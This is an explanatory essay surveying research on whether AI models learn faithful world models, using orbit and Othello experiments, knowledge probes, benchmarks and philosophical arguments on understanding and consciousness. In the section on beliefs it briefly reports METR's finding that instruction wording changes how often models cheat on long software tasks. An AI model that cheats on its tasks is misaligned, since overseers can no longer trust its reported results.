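D-IB = 1 − P(m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

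Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m<sub>D</sub>(x) is the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. R-IB (inductive bias towards respecting state) is how often two inputs with the same state get the same prediction. D-IB (inductive bias towards distinguishing state) is how often two inputs with different states get different predictions.

For example, a piece starts at the first of five positions on a line and moves right (R) or left (L). The inputs R and RRL both take it to position 2, and RR and RRRL both take it to position 3. The two positions can be labeled in four ways, and the table shows one fine-tuning run for each.

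| Learner | Predictions for R, RRL, RR, RRRL in the four runs | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the position | 0000, 0011, 1100, 1111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Follows the last move | 0000, 0101, 1010, 1111 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gives every input the same label | 0000, 0000, 1111, 1111 | 1 | 0 |

The second learner gives R and RRL the same label in only two of the four runs, and does the same with RR and RRRL, so its R-IB is 0.5. Of the four pairs with different positions, the two whose sequences end in the same move always get matching labels, and the other two get matching labels half the time. The average is 75%, so D-IB is 0.25.

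The ideal D-IB here is 0.5, because two random labels are equal half the time. The published scores use a different scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Replacing D-IB with 2 × D-IB and R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1 would put the example's scores on that scale. Random guessing would then score 0 on R-IB but 1 on D-IB, so a high D-IB means little by itself.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

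Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on this data. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, so they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

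That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets move little between observations. Judging by the paper's reported errors, a program that just repeated each planet's last position would account for about 99.8% of the variation around the average position in each orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 1/6,000 of that program's, so it had learned a lot about how planets move.

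In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

The team then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force itself, which Newton's law gives as

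F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the transformer received the true force at 1% of the positions and predicted the rest poorly. After further fine-tuning on about 10,000 simulated systems, the team used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions.

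| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m<sub>2</sub>) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

None of these makes physical sense, and three leave out distance. When the team gave a simple prediction method the true state, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search itself works.

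Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Its predictions clearly don't follow Newton's law, but the evidence that it uses a different law for each sample is weaker. The five samples are random selections from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned model produced all the predictions. When no short formula fits a set of predictions well, the search for one is likely to return a different poor fit each time. The five formulas therefore show only that the model has no simple law of force.

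A smaller experiment tested three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't say what they were. Within one solar system the masses are constant, so the force times the squared distance is constant too. In the paper's sample prompt, multiplying either of the first two known outcomes by its squared distance gives about 0.0212, and dividing this number by the squared distance at any other position gives the missing outcome. Yet most of the predictions were poor. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the failure was in recognising that it applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and the models are now old.

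### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on Othello and on the line with five positions. The table includes some networks that were only fine-tuned, with no earlier training. The LSTM, Mamba-2 and recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
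|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recurrent network, untrained | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

All the trained networks chose a legal move at least 99% of the time, yet none came close to 1 on both Othello scores. The scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. The trained transformer scored 0.86 and 0.36 with 10 examples instead of 100, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500.

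The networks seem to group boards partly by which moves are legal. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The transformer's D-IB scores fit this pattern, at 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Every type of network showed a gap in the same direction, both on the line and in Othello.

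This is consistent with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones two turns later, so a network that plays whole games legally needs more than the current list of legal moves. The network can keep that information and use it to play, but still rely on something else when it learns a new task.

### Do the scores predict learning?

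If the scores measure something useful, networks with better scores should more easily learn new tasks that depend on the board. Vafa and colleagues trained each network, with and without earlier training on Othello, to answer three questions from a list of moves: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and which colour has more along the edges. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance and a ratio of the two scores, which their text gives as R-IB/(1 − D-IB). They conclude that networks with better scores transfer better.

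The paper's published figures do not support this conclusion. The paper gives the correlations without their signs. Recalculating the correlations between this ratio and accuracy from its tables, using all ten networks, gives almost exactly the published sizes but with negative signs, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. The untrained recurrent network is largely responsible. Its scores are close to random guessing, but because its D-IB is 0.99, its ratio is about 23, while no other network's is above 5. It was also the least accurate network on two of the three tasks.

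Earlier training helped the networks learn these tasks. It raised the transformer's accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%, although its R-IB hardly changed and its D-IB fell. The training must have taught it something useful about the board that the two scores don't capture, probably in part because D-IB penalises a network for treating similar boards alike. Treating them alike is a mistake when the labels are random, but sensible for most real questions, such as which colour has more discs, because boards that differ by one disc usually have the same answer. The probe is therefore better evidence of which states a network keeps apart than of how well it will learn.

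### How a different design finds the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure on orbits to the network's design rather than to a general limit of prediction. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Every token started with a random list of numbers, so nothing initially marked interval 3,000 as next to interval 3,001, and the network had to learn the order of positions along each axis from the data.

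The network learned this order only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear relation between the trained network's token lists and the true coordinates, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network that cannot measure distance accurately cannot learn a force that depends on it. This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have handled distances better than the linear fit suggests.

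In simpler experiments with waves, they found that the error in the learned map followed

1 − R<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.52 D<sup>−1.15</sup> V<sup>1.33</sup>

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of intervals. Ten times as many intervals make the error about 21 times larger, and it takes about 14 times as much data to make up for that. With very large datasets the benefit of adding data slowed, and making the token lists longer hardly helped.

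They then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which preserves distances from the start. But small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to its own errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits more accurately than the version that used tokens.

The model still did not predict orbits by Newton's method. When it was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it was given only two, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

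Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity, and its location determines the force. The next position is approximately

r<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ 2r<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t−1</sub> − (Δt)<sup>2</sup> GM r<sub>t</sub>/|r<sub>t</sub>|<sup>3</sup>

where r<sub>t</sub> is the position at step t, Δt is the time between steps and M is the sun's mass. With GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, suppose a planet on a circular orbit moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). The force pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse by its shape alone, so a network with such a short view has little choice but to calculate the force.

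### Design, scale and built-in knowledge

The original network was trained on 20 billion tokens and did not find the law, while much smaller networks with a suitable design did. This is good evidence that more data and a larger model do not always make up for a poor input format. It is weaker evidence that a general-purpose network can discover laws by itself, because Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions knowing that Newton's equations need only two. They call this a minimal assumption, and it assumes much less than building in the law of gravity would, but somebody studying an unknown system would not know which window to choose.

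Liu and colleagues also set an easier task. Every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas the original solar systems had suns of different masses. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not how strongly its path bends, so a network would need at least three positions, or the mass itself, to distinguish a heavy sun from a light one. The evidence for the Newtonian model comes from linear probes, which show that the network encodes the force. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the network on small datasets to test whether it would use the force to learn something new, which was the original question.

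### Is Kepler's model unfaithful?

The network that used many past positions predicted orbits better than the one that calculated forces from the last two, because it could average out noise. Someone who judged the networks by prediction alone would therefore prefer the one that had not learned the law.

The network fits ellipses to orbits it has never seen, and a planet alone with its sun does follow an ellipse, so Liu and colleagues are too harsh when they describe this kind of curve-fitting as effectively memorising the training data. For such a system, anyone who knows the ellipse, the planet's position on it and the strength of the sun's gravity can calculate the force. The Keplerian model describes the shape of orbits accurately but does not include the force that causes them.

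The difference between Kepler's model and Newton's matters when something disturbs the orbit. If a sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. A system using Newton's law could predict this by changing one number, the sun's mass, while a system that continued the old ellipse would wrongly predict that the planet stays in orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that knowledge of mechanisms is what allows predictions far outside the training data. As with the faulty maps of five towns, whether Kepler's model is good enough depends on the questions we use it to answer, and a model of causes can be used to answer more of them.

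### Worlds that a system has to explore

The orbit networks learned from existing records. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test whether a system can work out the rules of a world by experimenting in it. In their method, WorldTest, the system first explores an environment with no goal, reward or time limit, then faces a task in a modified version of it. As in ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the system the rules, but in WorldTest the test begins only after exploration ends.

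Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of games such as Nim. Each world has three tasks: choosing the hidden part of a scene from six options, noticing when a rule changes, and reaching a target arrangement. The second task is especially relevant to whether a system has learned a law, because the system can notice that a rule has changed only if it knew what to expect under the original rule.

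| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Human baseline | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 39.9% |
| o3 (2025) | 27.5% |

Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% at reaching targets, 44.2% on hidden scenes and 19.8% at detecting changes. On hidden scenes, guessing would score about 17%.

The human baseline makes the gap between people and models look larger than it is. About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score as the baseline to exclude people who made little effort. If only a quarter of the people solved a problem, the baseline would still be 100%. Each model, by contrast, had a single attempt. The 2026 result is also quickly becoming outdated, since newer models have far surpassed Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3.

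How people and models explored is more informative than the totals. People often reset a world and repeated nearly the same actions with a small variation, as a scientist changes one thing at a time. Action sequences before and after a reset overlapped by 0.64 on average for people and by 0.19 to 0.36 for the five models in the main study. The models also reset and deliberately waited less than people did.

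Poor exploration is only part of the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules while exploring, compared with 92.5% for people, so it had seen most of what it needed. Warrier and colleagues found that models often noticed that new observations contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still answered according to the old rules.

### Videos of physical experiments

Video generators raise the same question with richer data. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, distinguish errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. A video with no visible errors of appearance can still contain errors of dynamics.

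The Physics-IQ benchmark compares generated videos with real ones. Its creators filmed 66 experiments from three angles, such as a ball knocking over dominoes, and filmed each experiment twice. A typical model receives a description and the last frame before the main event, then generates the next five seconds. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, corrected unclear descriptions, removed irrelevant movement from the recordings and gave each video the score

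s = ¼ (v<sub>1</sub>/r<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>/r<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>3</sub>/r<sub>3</sub> + r<sub>4</sub>/v<sub>4</sub>)

The first three terms measure how much the generated movement overlaps with the real movement in location, in location and timing, and in location and amount. The fourth compares pixel errors. Each v is the generated video's result, and each r is the second real recording's result. No term can exceed 1. For example, if the second recording overlaps with the first by 60% and the generated video overlaps with the first by 30%, that term is 0.5. A second real recording would therefore score 100 out of 100.

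The six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8. Grok Imagine Video scored highest. It got 52.7 for the place of movement but only 21.4 for place and time together, so its videos showed where something would happen much better than when.

These scores depend on things other than physics. With the original descriptions, the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 fell from 40.6 in October 2025 to 15.7 in April 2026, although the service kept the same name. Better descriptions raised the score to 26.5, mainly by stopping unwanted camera movement. The benchmark also penalises a video that obeys the laws of physics but shows a different possible outcome, and it does not check whether energy or momentum is conserved.

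*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tests the laws more directly. It measures quantities such as positions and angles in generated videos and checks whether they satisfy the relevant physical law. A ball can bounce differently from a filmed one and still pass if its bounce follows the law. Across 40 tasks and eight models, the paper found a gap between how smoothly the videos flowed and how well they passed the physical tests. Like the inductive bias probe, this method can test only for laws that researchers already know.

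## Is a faithful model enough for intelligence, understanding or a mind?

A weather simulator divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores the temperature, pressure and wind in each one, and uses the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. The stored values and the relations among them closely match the real atmosphere. Few people would call a good simulator intelligent, but it would be highly intelligent if faithful representation were enough for intelligence.

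One possible reason is that the simulator does nothing with its forecasts, since people choose what to ask it and decide whether to close the shutters. Another is that it doesn't learn. If someone fed it measurements from Mars, it would keep calculating with the values for Earth until a programmer changed them. We can't tell from this example which reason matters, because the simulator neither uses its forecasts nor learns.

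### Using a map and making one

Wu compares two systems that have the same map of six places. Both systems use their map, so the comparison isolates the second reason. The map records which of the fifteen pairs of places are joined by a passage. To find a route, each system starts at one place, lists its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, noting each place the first time it comes up. This procedure reaches nearer places before farther ones, so the first route it finds is always a shortest one. Anyone who has checked the map and the procedure can therefore trust the answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

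For each of the fifteen pairs of places, a tester could ask whether a passage joins them, whether any route does, and which route is shortest. The two systems would agree on all 45 answers. They differ only in how they respond to reports on a new environment. One can build any of the 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, maps that the fifteen possible passages allow, while the other keeps its old map.

A single possible case is enough to show that using a map perfectly doesn't guarantee the ability to make one. The example shows this even if the second system fails only because Wu designed it to, though it would then be weak support for a claim that real models can't learn.

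Learning also comes in several forms. In another of Wu's examples, devices may have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and one of six rules determines which devices belong to a category. Four labelled devices are enough to tell the rules apart.

| Rule | Gate only | Gate, shield, charge | Trigger, shield, charge | Trigger, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | no | no | yes | no |
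| Trigger or gate, and charge | no | yes | yes | no |
| Trigger and no shield | no | no | no | yes |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | yes | no | no | yes |
| Charge and no shield | no | no | no | no |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | no | yes | yes | yes |

A system that eliminates every rule contradicted by a label will find the right one, and can then classify the other twelve combinations of features. Another system might apply any rule stated in words but be unable to find the rule from the labels. A system that can learn from labels might still request them only for the device with none of the four features, which would never help because all six rules exclude that device. A system that has found the rule might lose it when its memory resets.

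Wu turns these differences into a table of what each kind of evidence justifies.

| What the evidence establishes | What it justifies attributing | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects what it does | Recognition across that range of presentations | Learning new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| The system applies a rule or map by a sound procedure | Correct use throughout that domain, including untested cases | Discovering the rule or rebuilding the map |
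| The system repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning from descriptions | Learning from examples or observations |
| The system repeatedly learns from observations that settle the answer | Learning from such observations | Choosing informative observations by itself |
| The system keeps and reuses what it learned across stated interruptions | Retention under those conditions | Retention for longer or in other conditions |

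The rows are not levels of intelligence, because a system may keep a map for years without being able to make one, or make a good map and lose it an hour later. The interventions on Othello-GPT belong in the second row, and solving an ARC puzzle from a few examples belongs in the fourth, although success on the puzzle is due to the whole procedure, including any search program around the model.

By Chollet's definition, a faithful internal model is not enough for intelligence, because a system can have one and use it well without being able to learn another. The internal model is still some evidence of an ability to learn, since something had to produce it, but it may have come from a training program that no longer runs or from a person who supplied it ready-made.

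### Facts that models hold but fail to state

A system can also have the correct information to answer a question and still get the question wrong. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer by hand if it was not among them.

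They then scored every candidate answer in four ways. Three of the scores used only the model's output probabilities. The fourth came from a linear probe of the model's internal activity. For each question, they measured knowledge as

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

where each pair consists of a right answer and a wrong one, and the ranking is correct if the right answer has the higher score.

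In one case, Gemma 2 was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model nearly always answered "BMW", a company that makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two right candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
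| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Across questions, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

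The probe is unlikely to have learned the answers by itself, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of its training. Its training examples of correct answers were ones the model had preferred, so a probe that had only learned to favour such answers would have ranked answers the model never gives near the bottom. The result is therefore good evidence that the information is in the model, but weaker evidence of a representation in Harding's sense, which requires the model to use the information for the task.

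In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They couldn't examine the internal activity of commercial models, so they relied on behaviour. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

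The leading models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it answered each question correctly for 93% of facts, and its failures were independent, it would answer all four correctly for only 75%. The pattern of failures is more informative: models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but they recognised the right answer equally well for both when it appeared in a list.

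A model can fail at the first step of an answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Among answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token made the models less accurate. The first token also gives away part of the answer, so some successes may be guesses. To check this, the researchers compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued more confidently from the correct tokens, which suggests that they recognised those tokens.

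A benchmark score can therefore understate what a model has learned. When models in the Wikipedia study reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Until a model can recall an encoded fact, through reasoning or some other method, that fact adds to its fidelity but not to its capability.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Understanding is narrower than intelligence in that it always concerns a particular subject. A person may understand chess but not tax law. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defines understanding as grasping how things are connected and distinguishes three kinds that researchers can look for inside a network.

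Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but such an extreme setting reveals little about how the model normally uses it.

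In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects things through facts about them. When Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" strengthen its representations of sports in general, while his name strengthens basketball and suppresses the alternatives. These links stay fixed after training. The main example of a factual representation that does change with events is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

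Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. The best evidence comes from a tiny network that learned to add modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums. At first it memorised them and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on unseen sums rose to almost 100%. In 2023 a team led by Neel Nanda worked out how. The network treats numbers as angles on a circle and scores each possible answer c by

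Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add, and k is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network uses five values of k, and an example with two shows why one is not enough.

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

With k = 1 alone, 14 scores almost as high as the right answer, 13, and with k = 20 alone, so does 30. Only 13 scores high on both. This method works for every sum, so the network no longer needs its memorised examples. It has learned a principle of arithmetic, although Wu points out that this doesn't show it could work out a different operation from a few new examples.

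Large models mix such methods with cruder ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last two digits and the last digit. In logic problems, mechanisms that respond to whether an argument's statements sound plausible can override one that follows the argument's form. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise. They conclude that behaviour that would show understanding in a person may not show it in a model, because a model can store far more memorised answers and shortcuts.

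They also reported that language models had difficulty discovering new principles after training, which the ARC puzzles require. The leading models have since become much better at those puzzles.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT's internal board to the jet streams in a climate model. No variable in the climate model stands for a jet stream, but an expert could find jet streams in the simulated winds, and nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe can read Othello-GPT's internal board, that the layout of this internal board resembles that of the real board, and that changing the internal board changes the network's moves.

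These points establish that the network represents the board, but all three also seem to apply to the climate model. An expert could read a jet stream by averaging the winds in the right boxes, the boxes are arranged like the sky, and moving the jet stream would move the simulated storms. If the network understands something and the climate model doesn't, there must be some other difference between them. Part of the answer might be that the addition network found its principle, whereas programmers gave the climate model the laws of physics, but this can't be the whole answer because people understand many principles they were taught.

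### Following every step without seeing the reason

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that tracking states and how they change leaves out part of what people mean by understanding. Their first case is a computer that Douglas Hofstadter imagined, built from dominoes that pop back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone stands 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. Chains of falling dominoes then try possible divisors. A signal runs down one row if any of them divides 641, and down another if none does.

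Suppose a visitor asks why the dominoes in the divisor row never fall. A system that tracks every domino can answer that the neighbouring ones never fell, and can explain those in the same way, back to the start. A better explanation is that 641 is prime. This explains the whole pattern at once, but it isn't in any list of which dominoes are standing and which have fallen.

Their second case is mathematical proof. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in that order, as well as whether each is correct. Don Zagier's proof about sums of two squares illustrates the difference. For the prime number 13, it considers the positive whole numbers that satisfy

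x<sup>2</sup> + 4yz = 13

The three solutions for (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z turns the first two into each other and leaves the third unchanged, because its y and z are equal. The third solution gives 13 = 3<sup>2</sup> + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>2</sup>. The full proof covers every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It uses a cleverer pairing to show that the number of solutions is always odd, so the swap must leave at least one unchanged.

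A reader can check all of this and still not know why anyone would begin with x<sup>2</sup> + 4yz. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026 is a much larger example. It passed its machine checks, but the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it.

The third case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. In hydrogen, a jump from the third orbit to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts of energy as red light. A system could simulate every such jump correctly. But Karl Popper held that nobody understands the theory without knowing the problem it was meant to solve, namely why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

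An obvious reply is that a world model could include these things too, with a state for "641 is prime" linked to the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, no failure of understanding could count against the theory that understanding is having a world model. They are right about the general theory, but it is easy to test whether a particular network has such a state. Researchers could look for activity that stands for primality, change it, and see whether the network's predictions about the two rows change too. They could also test whether the network predicts the outcome for 643 without following each domino.

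Gupta and Pruthi's cases show that faithfully representing the dominoes is different from faithfully representing the facts that explain them, so anyone who claims that a system understands has to specify which of these the system represents. Gupta and Pruthi don't deny that AI systems can understand.

### Meaning and the practice of giving reasons

Some philosophers think no internal structure, however rich, could be enough. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Robert Brandom's inferentialism, the view that meaning comes from taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. For example, an engineer who says that a bridge can carry ten tonnes makes a commitment. Her colleagues can ask for her calculations, hold her to what follows from them, and stop relying on her if she can't defend them.

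A language model can produce the same sentence, but Fenoglio argues that only people decide whether it is correct, answer for its consequences, and give it whatever standing it has. On this view, a representation with no place in this practice has no meaning of its own. This goes further than the octopus argument, which left open the possibility that contact with the world might supply what text lacks. For Fenoglio, a camera, robot body or better world model cannot help, because none of them gives the model a position among people who hold one another to account.

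He accepts that no behaviour could prove that a system has such a position, and leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. His view explains authority well. For example, a judge's signature gives a court order force that a passer-by's identical signature would not, because of the judge's position.

Fenoglio's argument is a better reason to deny that a model makes assertions than to deny that it represents anything. A rat gives no reasons, but its map of a maze can be wrong, and the error can explain why the rat went the wrong way. Beckmann and Queloz mention two sources for a standard of correctness besides giving reasons. On one theory, it is enough that others can judge the system's use of a concept. On the other, a state's function determines what it represents, and training can supply that function. On either theory, a network's map could be wrong even if the network could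 not give reasons for it.

### Do accurate representations amount to beliefs?

In 2024 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein asked whether ChatGPT has a mind, by which they meant beliefs, desires and intentions. The first of the two things they looked for was internal representations. They went through the main theories of representation, which are based on information, causes, shared structure or function, and argued that language models meet key conditions of each.

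The second was a stable disposition to act. Someone who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, put on a coat or stay indoors, depending on what is available. Without such a pattern, a representation of rain would not function as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein found some evidence of this disposition in experiments with strategic games, but considered it inconclusive.

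Models now work on software tasks that take people many hours, which gives researchers much more behaviour to study. Such persistent work looks like the pursuit of a goal. But METR warns that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, which suggests that its apparent aims are not very stable. People also respond to wording, so the stability of aims is a matter of degree.

Gemma's answer about the Volvo bus raises a further difficulty, because what counts as its belief depends on the definition. The model outputs "BMW", while the probe of its internal activity ranks "Volvo Buses" first. Gemma believes that BMW makes the bus if a belief is whatever guides action, but it may believe that Volvo Buses does if a belief is whatever the system marks as true internally. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards require both accuracy and use, so neither state clearly qualifies as a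 belief.

### Consciousness and moral status

A system could have beliefs and reason well without having any experiences. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* defines intelligence as flexible success in many environments, and notes that someone could call a corporation intelligent without thinking it is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what a system does, from consciousness, which concerns what it experiences. He thinks people confuse the two because they occur together in humans.

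Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. In his view, experience arises from the brain's task of keeping the body alive. If he is right, adding detail to a computer simulation of a brain would not make it more conscious, just as adding detail to a simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wetter.

Functionalists, who believe that mental states depend on how a system is organised, not what it is made of, reply that a simulated calculator really does add. David Chalmers supports their view by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave normally throughout, and it seems odd that experience would vanish at one particular neuron or fade without the person noticing. Seth doubts that a chip could do everything a living cell does, and the thought experiment can't settle that.

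Neither side infers consciousness from intelligence alone. Functionalists think consciousness depends on having the right organisation, which good scores and accurate internal representations don't guarantee. Researchers who study AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to consider, therefore look for more specific features. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. These include processing that feeds back on itself, a limited workspace that shares its contents with the rest of the system, and monitoring of the system's own perceptions. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of that time.

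A 2024 report by Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treated robust agency as another possible basis for moral status. By this they meant pursuing goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and perhaps reflecting on them. So evidence about beliefs may matter morally even if nobody can settle whether AI systems have experiences.

In 2026, after those reports, Anthropic published a study in which exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer. The study presented its findings as evidence of a workspace, which bears directly on one of the 14 indicators. The importance of this evidence depends on whether workspace theories of consciousness are right, and it would count for little under Seth's theory.

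### Do critics hold machines to a different standard?

Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, thinks that many critics of AI repeat an old mistake. They concede that a system performs well, then call the performance imitation no matter what further evidence appears. Some eighteenth-century readers treated the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, this way, and scientists have done the same with animals. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one the other bee had moved. Critics still insisted that insects act only by reflex.

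Gilestro proposes seven tests for this mistake. Under the first three, an argument fails outright if no evidence could change the critic's mind, if the critic says that some unobservable essence is missing, or if the verdict depends on what the system is rather than what it does. The other four count against an argument only when they form a pattern: the critic uses a different standard for humans, changes the goal once a system reaches it, objects to how a system succeeds, or holds its training against it although people also learn from teachers. Gilestro asks critics to name in advance a test they would accept, and to accept the same result as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

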